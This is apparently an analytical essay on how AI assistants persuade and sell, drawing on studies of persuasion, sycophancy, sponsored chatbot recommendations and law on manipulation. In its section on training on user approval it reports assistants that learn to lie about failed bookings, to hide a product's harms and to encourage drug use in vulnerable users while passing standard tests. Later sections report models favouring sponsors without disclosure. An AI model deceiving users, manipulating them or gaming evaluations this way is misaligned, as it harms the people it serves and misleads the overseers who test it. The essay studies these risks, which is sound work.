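A saver who doesn't mind which plan they hold may still care how they came to choose it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call people's preferences about their own preferences "meta-preferences". For example, someone who dislikes exercise but wishes they didn't would welcome a system that changed this. Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems to learn and respect such wishes, which would give the user some weight against r. They concede that a system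 could then change the meta-preferences instead.

### Slower versions of the same loop

Sales managers have long refined their pitches by hand, through trial and error. A firm teaches new staff the script that closed the most sales last year, and a commission rewards each clerk for finding out what works. Websites use A/B tests, showing each visitor one of two pages at random and keeping the page that sells more.

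Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next, continuously adjust their choices based on how users respond. Ashton and Franklin note that if a company trains one to maximize engagement, the system has an incentive to change what users like so that they become easier to predict. The continuous updating also makes it hard to tell whether the system has learned users' tastes or changed them.

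The loop is not new, but the clerk, the web designer and the recommender all choose among things that people made. A copywriter has to think of each slogan, and may reject some as dishonest before any customer reads them. A language model can write thousands of candidates at almost no cost, as well as choose among them.

### How much extra versions help

Suppose the effects of different versions of the pitch for Plan A are normally distributed with standard deviation s. On average, the best of 5 randomly drawn versions is about 1.2s better than the average version, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9s better. If s is one percentage point and half of savers choose Plan A when they see an average pitch, the best of 5 raises the share to about 51% and the best of 10,000 to about 54%. Drawing 2,000 times as many versions makes the gain only a little over three times as large, because very good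 versions are rare.

The company would also have to know which version is best, and it can only estimate this from a sample of savers. If the estimates carry random error with standard deviation σ, the expected gain shrinks by the factor

s / √(s² + σ²)

Noise spreads measured results more widely than true effects, which enlarges the winner's measured lead. But on average only the fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the enlargement by this fraction gives the factor above.

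The table shows how this affects a company that splits a million savers evenly among the versions it tests, when s is one percentage point.

| Versions tested | Savers who see each version | Winner's measured lead over the average version | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 1.2 pp | 1.2 pp |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.8 pp | 2.2 pp |
| 10,000 | 100 | 19.6 pp | 0.8 pp |

With 10,000 versions, the company would think it had found a pitch that beats the average by 20 points, but would do worse than if it had tested five. Small true effects make this worse, because when the noise is much larger than s, halving s cuts the gain to about a quarter. Most brands' television advertising had so little effect on sales that a search among similar commercials would mostly pick ones that did well by chance.

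A company can avoid part of this problem by using software trained on past conversations to predict how well each draft will work. It then doesn't need a new group of savers to test every version. The predictions have errors of their own, but the software can score a draft while the customer waits.

### Optimizing a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the study of 19 models that Simon cites, tested such a predictor. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with a model that argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. As in the later contest with expert humans, the researchers measured how many points the conversations moved opinions on a scale of 0 to 100.

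The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two freely available Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o from August 2024. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), lead author Kobi Hackenburg says that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. Using this method therefore doesn't require a large AI company, though reaching an audience may.

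Training the Llama models to imitate the 9,000 or so most persuasive conversations did not detectably increase persuasion. Selection added much less, about 0.6 points, with commercial models such as GPT-4.5. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from (a smaller s in the savings example).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that post-training (training that shapes a model's behavior after its initial training) made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. The most persuasive of eight prompts, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked for persuasion. Personalization added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1, even when the model had people's demographic details, their starting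 opinion and their reasons for it.

A developer's own post-training could also change how persuasive a model is. Of two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, the newer was 3.5 points more persuasive, about twice the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with ten times the computing power. OpenAI had post-trained the two versions differently but does not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meant to make the newer one more persuasive.

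The more persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking software, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. When the newer version was told to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other prompts. Best-of-12 selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate, so participants read roughly six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

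The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told a Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, models made false claims because they ran short of true ones when pressed for more facts. The reward model scored replies only on how far they moved people, so errors didn't lower the score. A company could add a penalty for inaccuracy to r, but it would have to value accuracy enough to give up some persuasiveness.

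Selecting among 12 replies made the Llama models state about one more fact per conversation. Making more claims was associated with greater persuasion, as it was in the contest with expert humans. This is an ordinary tactic that any competitive debater knows. These results don't support Jones and Bergen's worry about arguments that work in ways nobody can understand, although this selection is a weak form of optimization compared with repeatedly retraining a model for the same goal.

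### Training on users' approval

Developers of ordinary assistants have more reason to reward them for satisfying users than for changing users' politics. When a user clicks a thumbs-up button, the company gets free training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training on such feedback can produce manipulation. In each round, small models that are now several generations old talked with users played by another language model, and were then trained on the users' positive or negative ratings.

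One assistant helped people book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so within a few rounds the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Another assistant advised people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. In this simulation, those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the harms, and many more users went ahead. Like the saver, these users had no settled view, so the assistant's account of the options largely determined their choice. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic.

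They also tested what happens when only a few people reward bad advice. In a simulated therapy service, 2% of users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rated it highly for endorsing things like drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged such behavior, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and offensive language did not change.

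The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data left much of the behavior in place but improved the test scores, which could mislead a developer. When a second model screened out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but began to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

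Since simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, the most useful later evidence comes from people. Williams and colleagues point to a user study, published at about the same time, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that several changes had probably combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither case was as extreme as the simulated therapist, but in both, training on approval moved a model away from honest advice.

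### Whether flattery distorts decisions

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, does not necessarily change what people do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, including dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, choosing how much to give a stranger, and forecasting a company's earnings. Each participant faced ten of the decisions. For each one, they read the problem, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided immediately or first discussed it for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

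The chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it flattered users more than it criticized them in all 30 tasks. Yet people who talked to it made less extreme choices. Without the chat, participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. The chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Before seeing the results, 82% of 249 researchers in economics, psychology and computer science predicted that the gap would widen.

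Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that a one-sided answer can still be informative. A saver who leans toward Plan A has probably already thought of the case for A, so one argument for B that they overlooked may inform them more than two more arguments for A. Consistent with this, the chat reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

Sycophancy does matter, as the researchers found when they instructed a second version of the chatbot to build up users' confidence in their leaning. About 77% of its arguments supported the user, compared with 62% for the ordinary version. The gap was about the same as without any chat, so the extra flattery cancelled the benefit but did not make people more extreme than they would have been alone. This version left participants surer of their answers than the ordinary one did, although it improved their accuracy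 less.

There is also some evidence against the idea that user demand will push companies toward ever more flattery. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

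The experiment is reassuring about flattery in short conversations, but it does not settle the larger question about optimization. The more sycophantic version was following an instruction and had not been trained on these users' reactions. The average over 1,510 people would barely change if a model misled 2% of them and advised the rest well. The measure also captures only whether the chat pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. If an assistant nudged everyone equally toward Plan A, the gap between the two groups would not change.

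Conlon and Schwardmann studied a chatbot that follows the user's leaning. A seller would set r to reward the same choice whatever the user's leaning, and this would have the most effect on people with no leaning. The political experiments are better evidence for the seller's case, since the researchers assigned the model a position and optimized it to win people over. They suggest gains of a few points on a 100-point scale, a real advantage but far from control over what people think.

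### When no one chose the tactic

Someone writes a sales script and a manager approves it. If a clerk invents a closing date to earn a commission, the bank can usually find out who did it and ask why. Commissions encourage tactics that managers never see, but a person still decides to use each one.

In the booking simulation, the assistant lied because the researchers rewarded high ratings and lying raised them. Nobody had decided that it should lie. When the researchers screened out the lies, training produced a different evasion, which they had not asked for either. If software picks the best of 12 drafts for each reply, a seven-turn conversation involves 84 drafts, and in ordinary use no employee would read any of them before the customer read the selected replies.

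The company still chose r, and one can reasonably hold it responsible for what r rewards, as people hold a bank responsible for a sales target that rewards lying. But the target in the simulation was user satisfaction, which sounds sensible, and standard tests gave little warning. An employee who set that target and found nothing wrong in those tests would have a better excuse than the clerk.

Optimizing how options are presented therefore mainly weakens accountability for bad advice. Training can produce a tactic that no person chose or even noticed, and it is then unclear whether to blame whoever set the reward, whoever ran the training, or the company that offered the assistant to savers.

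## Adviser and seller in the same conversation

Even an accountable company can profit from the advice its assistant gives, and a saver who knew this would weigh the advice differently. People discount a dealer's praise of his own cars but trust the same praise from a friend who repairs cars. In 1994 the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about persuaders' aims and methods. This knowledge helps people only if they notice that someone is trying to persuade them.

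A sales pitch is harder to notice when it comes from someone who is also giving advice. A bank clerk who asks a saver about their goals, explains the difference between a fixed and a variable rate and then recommends Plan A sounds like an adviser throughout. If the bank pays him a bonus for every Plan A, he is also a seller. An AI assistant can likewise be both adviser and seller to someone who has spent months asking it about recipes, tax forms and a parent's illness. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) warns that people who treat chatbots as companions or therapists can easily forget that companies build them to make a profit.

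### Human advisers with something to sell

Human advisers have long acted as sellers too. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers in the Boston area, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a habit of chasing recent winners, which brings advisers business. Others held cheap, well-diversified index funds, which earn advisers very little. The advisers tended to encourage chasing returns, which an adviser who cared only about the client would have discouraged. They also pushed clients toward actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a sound, cheap portfolio.

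These advisers were not necessarily cynical, and may have believed in the products that paid them, as the Canadian advisers seem to have done.

Medicine offers a similar case. DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched records of drug companies' payments to American doctors with what those doctors prescribed to patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Most of the payments were meals worth less than $20. Doctors who received a single meal promoting a drug had higher odds of prescribing it over its competitors. The odds were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant. The study can't rule out that companies buy meals for doctors who already like their products. Still, the association is consistent across studies. Of the 36 that Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed, 30 found a positive association between payments and prescribing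 in every analysis.

Advertising to patients seems to have less effect. American drug advertising reaches Canada, where such advertising is illegal. *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising*, a 2008 study, compared English-speaking provinces with mostly French-speaking Quebec, where fewer people would have seen the ads. Prescribing rose for only one of three drugs, although their makers spent between $194 million and $314 million advertising each one. As with savings, companies seem to influence choices more effectively through advisers than through television, so they have an incentive to pay for access to advisers.

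### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when an AI system is both adviser and seller. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalog of 5,495 real titles, which cost $7.40 on average. The software secretly picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be the sponsored ones, so readers had no reason to prefer them, and someone choosing at random would have taken one about 20% of the time.

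One group used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. The other four talked to a chatbot that searched the catalog and displayed books in a row that users could swipe through. The chatbot ran on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In the first chatbot group, it put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, it had instructions to persuade readers to choose the sponsored books. The third group used the same persuasive chatbot, but readers were warned beforehand that it would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the fourth, the persuasive chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

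| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the sponsored books | Change in share keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp (possibly chance) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
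| Chatbot that persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. Nearly half of the readers who would have chosen an unsponsored book with the neutral chatbot chose a sponsored one instead. The five models did not differ significantly.

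The share of readers choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true effect could be a drop of 12 points or nothing. Salvi and his co-authors ran the labeled version two weeks after the unlabeled one, with new participants, which makes this comparison a little less reliable than those within each round. More than half of the readers who had been told about the promotion still chose a promoted book.

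Only 22.3% of readers in the persuasion group reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favored. The middle column of the table gives the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were promoted, counting readers who noticed no bias as zero. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias. Hiding its intent also made the chatbot less persuasive, so a company would lose some sales, but it would still sell far more sponsored books than with neutral descriptions.

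After choosing, readers could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction, since people it had steered valued their books as much as everyone else did. A simpler explanation may be that people who form a preference while choosing are equally content with whichever book they end up with. About two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so most cannot have felt strongly about their choice.

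The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Most of the others did not mind having been steered, at least when choosing a novel. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels and the warning, which suggests that they had not learned from the labels what they later found important.

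The chatbots mostly used familiar methods. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, praised it more warmly and connected it to the reader's tastes. They added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. These caveats and flat descriptions were more closely associated with readers choosing the sponsored book than any form of praise was, but the models chose their own tactics, so this does not show which tactic caused the choice. The chatbots rarely made up claims outright, and much of the steering was in what they said about the alternatives, so a reader who checked every sentence about the sponsored book would have found little wrong.

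A human bookseller can do all of this too. The experiment compared a chatbot that tried to persuade shoppers with one that didn't and with a search page, which cannot make a sales pitch. No group dealt with a human salesperson on commission, so the study cannot show that AI is more persuasive than a good seller. A bookseller asked for a recommendation might also steer half the customers who would otherwise buy something else. The stakes were low, and each person had only one session with the chatbot. It is unclear whether the results would carry over to a choice like a five-year savings plan, where people might check more carefully.

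### Models caught between a customer and a sponsor

The researchers in the book experiment told the models to sell. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a milder suggestion and measured how they resolved the conflict between the customer's interests and the sponsor's. In their scenario, a customer asks a travel assistant to recommend a flight. The assistant knows of a cheap flight and a sponsored one that costs nearly twice as much, and it has been asked, but not required, to prioritize the sponsoring airlines.

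Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time to customers whose requests suggested that they were well off, and 48.6% of the time to poorer ones.

To see what the models were responding to, Wu and her co-authors varied the customer's wealth and the commission, and fitted an equation:

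P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c − s)/w + γrs)

Here c is the price of the cheap flight, s the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission as a share of the price. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term (c − s)/w is negative because the sponsored flight costs more, and it is further below zero for poorer customers. A high β therefore makes the model avoid the sponsored flight when the extra cost is large relative to the customer's wealth, and a high γ makes it recommend that flight more as the commission grows.

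Most models gave some weight to the customer's interests. Their response to the commission was less consistent, perhaps partly because some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a bigger commission could hardly raise the rate. This evidence suggests that merely mentioning a sponsor can affect a model's recommendations more than how much the sponsor pays, whereas a human seller would probably care about the amount.

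In another test, customers asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The models told no detectable lies about prices, times or stopovers, but on average they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned the sponsored flight. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which favored the customer more than most models in the first test, didn't disclose it in 98% of cases.

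The worst results came when a customer in financial trouble asked for advice. The assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. These lenders make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loans, while each of the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

The travel blog View from the Wing reasonably objected, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the flight experiments show only that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest ticket is not always the best one. The experiments are indeed no evidence that any company's assistant currently favors sponsors. But obedience does not explain why models given the same suggestion differed so much. Nor does it explain why, when the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's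 interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. A company that gave those two models this instruction could have ended up with a worse adviser.

Customers may also be able to protect themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that such a request, about thirty tokens long (some twenty words), removed the sponsored effect on every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A warning like the one in the book experiment leaves the assistant free to write a paragraph about one book and a dull sentence about the others, while a table gives each option the same space. Tables should work best for flights and savings plans, which people can compare by price and terms, but they will help only people who think to ask for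 one.

### An ad the model has only read

Commercial influence can also affect an AI's answer when the AI has no instruction to sell. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports a study that Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November. They gave 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same medical cases, either alone or after a clearly labeled advertisement for a real drug. They collected 258,559 responses across 33 scenarios.

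When the models had to choose among four named drugs, the ad raised the share of times they picked the advertised one from 35.0% to 47.6%. In four combinations of model and scenario, the share rose from 0 to 100%. The ads did not clearly increase recommendations of drugs that were worse for the patient or of supplements without good evidence. So the ads mattered most where several drugs were acceptable, much as a saver's adviser has most influence when no plan is clearly better.

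When models chose the advertised drug, their written answers repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers, but only 29.9% mentioned the ad. Omar remarked that the answers often looked reasonable. A doctor reading one would find an appropriate drug with a sensible justification, and would have to rerun the case without the ad to see that anything had changed.

That kind of rerun is easy with a model but impossible with a doctor who has attended a sponsored lunch. This is an advantage of AI advice, provided someone outside the company can test the assistant people actually use. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that models from different companies reacted differently. In an earlier version of the study, Google's models shifted most and Anthropic's changed little. The researchers did not examine whether the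 altered answers affected prescriptions or patients.

### What companies say about advertising

These experiments put ads inside the assistant's answers, which the companies behind the largest assistants say they do not do. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. In its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they would be labeled and separate from the answer, and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. It ruled out ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, but it planned to choose ads using the topic of the conversation and, for some users, their past chats.

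Anthropic announced in the same month that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads, neither sponsored links beside the conversation nor paid mentions in its answers, but left open the possibility of changing this policy. According to the 2024 paper *Ads that Talk Back*, Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to personalize ads that year.

The book experiment gives some reason to think that keeping ads separate from the answer, if OpenAI does so, matters more than labelling them. Sponsored books gained little when the chatbot only listed them first and a great deal when it argued for them. But keeping ads out of the answer takes more than telling the model to ignore them. Omar's models had no instruction to promote anything, and the advertised drug still gained 12.6 points because the ad was in the text they read before answering. In the safest design,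 the ad would be chosen after the model finished writing and never shown to it, even later in the same conversation.

Other income could also create a conflict. View from the Wing quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT. He was more open to letting users book the best hotel with one click and taking the same cut as from any other hotel. An equal cut removes the reason to prefer one hotel over another at the same price. But the company still earns more from an expensive room if the cut is a percentage, and it earns nothing if the assistant advises the user to stay home.

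These are all promises, which companies can revise. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with ads earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

### Duties of advisers and rules for advertisers

Advisers have stricter legal duties than advertisers. In the United States, registered investment advisers owe clients duties of care and loyalty. They must not put their own interests ahead of a client's, and must disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Brokers have a related duty to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. The European Union's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires firms to act in their clients' best interests and bars advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions paid by the makers of the products they recommend.

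An advertiser owes its audience no loyalty. A bank may praise Plan A on a billboard without mentioning that Plan B suits many people better, but it must not deceive them, and they must be able to recognize the ad as an ad.

These advertising rules apply to businesses whatever tools they use, including AI assistants. In the United States the main one is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Wu and colleagues explain that the commission has treated a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. In 2020 it brought such a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans. An assistant that named Plan A because the provider had paid, and presented this as its honest opinion, would be doing much the same thing. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices also bans paid placement in search results without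 clear disclosure, and hiding the commercial purpose of a message.

Advisers' duties apply to AI much less evenly. An American company that sells automated investment advice has to follow the same rules as a human adviser. A general assistant is harder to classify, because the rules cover people who are paid to advise on securities, and its company charges for a tool with many other uses. If Plan A is an ordinary bank deposit, it isn't a security, and neither the assistant nor the bank clerk would owe the saver an investment adviser's duty of loyalty. The EU's rules similarly depend on whether a firm is providing an investment service. In 2023 the American securities regulator proposed making brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralize, not just disclose, conflicts of interest in the predictive software they use with investors, including AI. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

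So a general assistant can sound like an adviser while the company behind it has mostly an advertiser's duties, mainly disclosure. Disclosure did little in the book experiment, and it has also worked poorly with human advisers. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

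A 2025 Utah law goes further for mental-health chatbots. It forbids them to advertise a product in conversation without identifying the ad and disclosing the sponsorship, and forbids their suppliers to use what a person has typed to choose the ads. Laws that require software to reveal that it is not human, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, don't address the problem, because a saver can know they are talking to a machine without knowing who paid for its answer.

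Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices and has applied since February 2025, comes closest. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the techniques also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

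The chatbot that hid its intent in the book experiment could plausibly meet every condition except the last, because receiving one novel instead of another does nobody significant harm. A saver who locks up money they will need next spring might suffer such harm. An assistant that steered people in financial trouble toward payday loans is a stronger case, because it might also be exploiting their economic situation. Whether the ban would cover an assistant that cost a million savers €50 each is less clear. The article mentions harm to groups, but it also requires manipulation, and according to the Act's preamble, lawful ordinary advertising is not manipulation in itself. Describing the unsponsored plan in a dull but accurate sentence might well pass as ordinary advertising.

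Company liability helps when a chatbot says something plainly false. Wu and colleagues mention that Air Canada eventually had to honor a refund policy its chatbot had made up. A saver would have no false statement to point to if an assistant described two plans accurately but spoke more warmly of one.

Combining the roles of adviser and seller mainly weakens one limit on influence, which is that people can see the motives behind it. People often miss human advisers' motives too, as the clients in Boston and the patients of doctors who accepted free lunches probably did. But a client can at least ask an adviser how he earns his money, and a shopper knows whose shop they are in. An AI assistant sounds the same whether or not a recommendation is paid for, and it may not know, or may not mention, that someone has paid.

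## Whether the differences change what is ethically acceptable

An assistant's advice may be legal and still be wrong to offer. Someone who thinks AI adds nothing new can appeal to a parity principle, which holds that any influence permissible from a friend or a salesperson is also permissible from an AI system. This seems fair, since it would be odd to condemn software for a sentence that people happily accept from a relative.

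### One recommendation from three sources

Someone might be told, "Choose Plan A, because it pays half a point more and you won't need the money soon," when both reasons are true as far as anyone can tell.

If the brother-in-law says this over dinner, he does nothing wrong, even if the saver later needs the money and has to pay a penalty. People expect their friends to be sincere and not reckless, but they don't expect them to study the market first.

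A bank clerk who earns a bonus for each Plan A can say the same sentence without wronging anyone if the saver knows about the bonus. If he hides it and presents himself as a neutral adviser, most people would say he has wronged the saver, although his words are as true as the brother-in-law's. So the parity principle fails if it is only about words. Even when both speakers are human, whether a sentence is acceptable depends on what the speaker stands to gain, whether the listener knows this, and what role the speaker has taken on.

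A more careful version of the principle is that two influences deserve the same judgment when they are alike in every way that matters morally. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it leaves open whether AI raises a new problem, because people can still disagree about which features matter and whether AI influence shares them.

Reach is one feature that matters. Suppose the assistant recommends Plan A to a million savers and its company gains nothing from the plan. Each conversation is then much like the one at dinner. Suppose also that 2% of those savers will need their money early and lose €500 each. The brother-in-law exposes one saver to an expected loss of €10, so nobody would ask him to spend €100,000 on finding out which savers should avoid the plan. Among the company's million savers, about 20,000 will lose €10 million in total. A €100,000 study that prevented only a tenth of that loss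 would save ten times its cost, so the company ought to pay for it.

This requires no special rule for AI. People should take precautions that take little effort compared with the harm they prevent, so anyone who advises more people should take more of them. A newspaper columnist who recommends Plan A to a million readers has the same duty to check. The defender of parity can therefore keep the principle, but should compare a widely used assistant with the columnist rather than the brother-in-law.

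### Why human standards may be too lenient

Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people apply to one another, because the usual standards developed in response to the ways humans mislead each other.

People tolerate much mild deception. A lawyer tells the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, whatever she really thinks. A car manufacturer advertises its safety award and doesn't mention that a competitor won one from a more credible organization. Tarsney thinks the harm is manageable partly because listeners expect such deception and understand other people well enough to adjust for it. People are also roughly equal in their ability to reason and communicate, which limits how much anyone can gain by subtle misdirection. For example, it is easier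 to take someone's life savings with an outright lie than with carefully chosen truths.

Tarsney expects AI to weaken both protections. AI systems can produce far more persuasive content than people can, and may come to produce better content, so that carefully chosen truths could do as much damage as lies do now. Rival persuaders may not balance each other, since one political party might get a cutting-edge system a few months before the other. People also come to trust systems they use constantly. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that they could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. He also cites a practical argument from Evans and colleagues that strict rules may be easier to enforce on AI than on people. Checking a machine's statements can be easier, and its right to lie, if it has one, matters less than a person's.

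The evidence supports these reasons unevenly. The contest with elite debaters suggested that AI's lead comes from quantity rather than a subtler kind of persuasion, which supports the worry about quantity. The book experiment supports the worry about selective use of the truth, because the chatbot steered readers while rarely making anything up. Enforcement looks more practical with AI because assistants are easier to test than people.

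None of this contradicts the careful version of parity. Tarsney wants different rules because he thinks the conditions that make mild deception tolerable among people will be weaker with AI.

### Manipulation that nobody intends

A stricter standard needs a definition of what it forbids, and many definitions of manipulation require intent. According to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, the philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. His account fits a clerk who invents a closing date better than it fits the simulated booking assistant that learned to lie about tickets, because nobody intended the assistant's lie.

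Dropping the requirement of intent creates the opposite difficulty, because a definition based only on whether an influence bypassed someone's judgment would count too much as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes Daniel, a man whom another person's influence suddenly fills with a desire to get drunk and relive the early days of an old relationship. This bypasses his judgment, but the other person has not manipulated him.

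Tarsney and the philosopher Michael Klenk propose different solutions. Tarsney judges a statement by its effect. He calls it manipulative if it tends to move a person toward a choice that they would consider worse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they had seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think about it. He relies on the person's own judgment rather than on what is objectively good for them, because an objective standard would allow an AI system to deceive people for their own benefit, for example by hiding the side effects of vaccines or exaggerating the health benefits of exercise.

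Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence, whether hidden or open. The influence aims to be effective, and whoever or whatever exerts it is indifferent to whether it shows the person reasons. According to Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, the influence must have a function but need not be intended. On this account Daniel was not manipulated, since it was nobody's function to make him want a drink.

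How manipulation is defined has practical consequences. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions to searchlights, which bring some things into view and leave others in the dark. One of his examples is a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Designers who thought manipulation had to be hidden might let this through because the pressure is open.

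The table applies the three definitions to the savings and booking examples.

| Case | Noggle: someone intends a mistake | Tarsney: the choice moves away from an informed one | Klenk: effective but indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings teaches an assistant to lie about tickets | No | Yes | Yes |
| An accident of its training text makes an assistant favor Plan A, and an informed saver would prefer B | No | Yes | Probably not |
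| A company optimizes its assistant to sell Plan A, and an informed saver would prefer A | Probably not | No | Yes |
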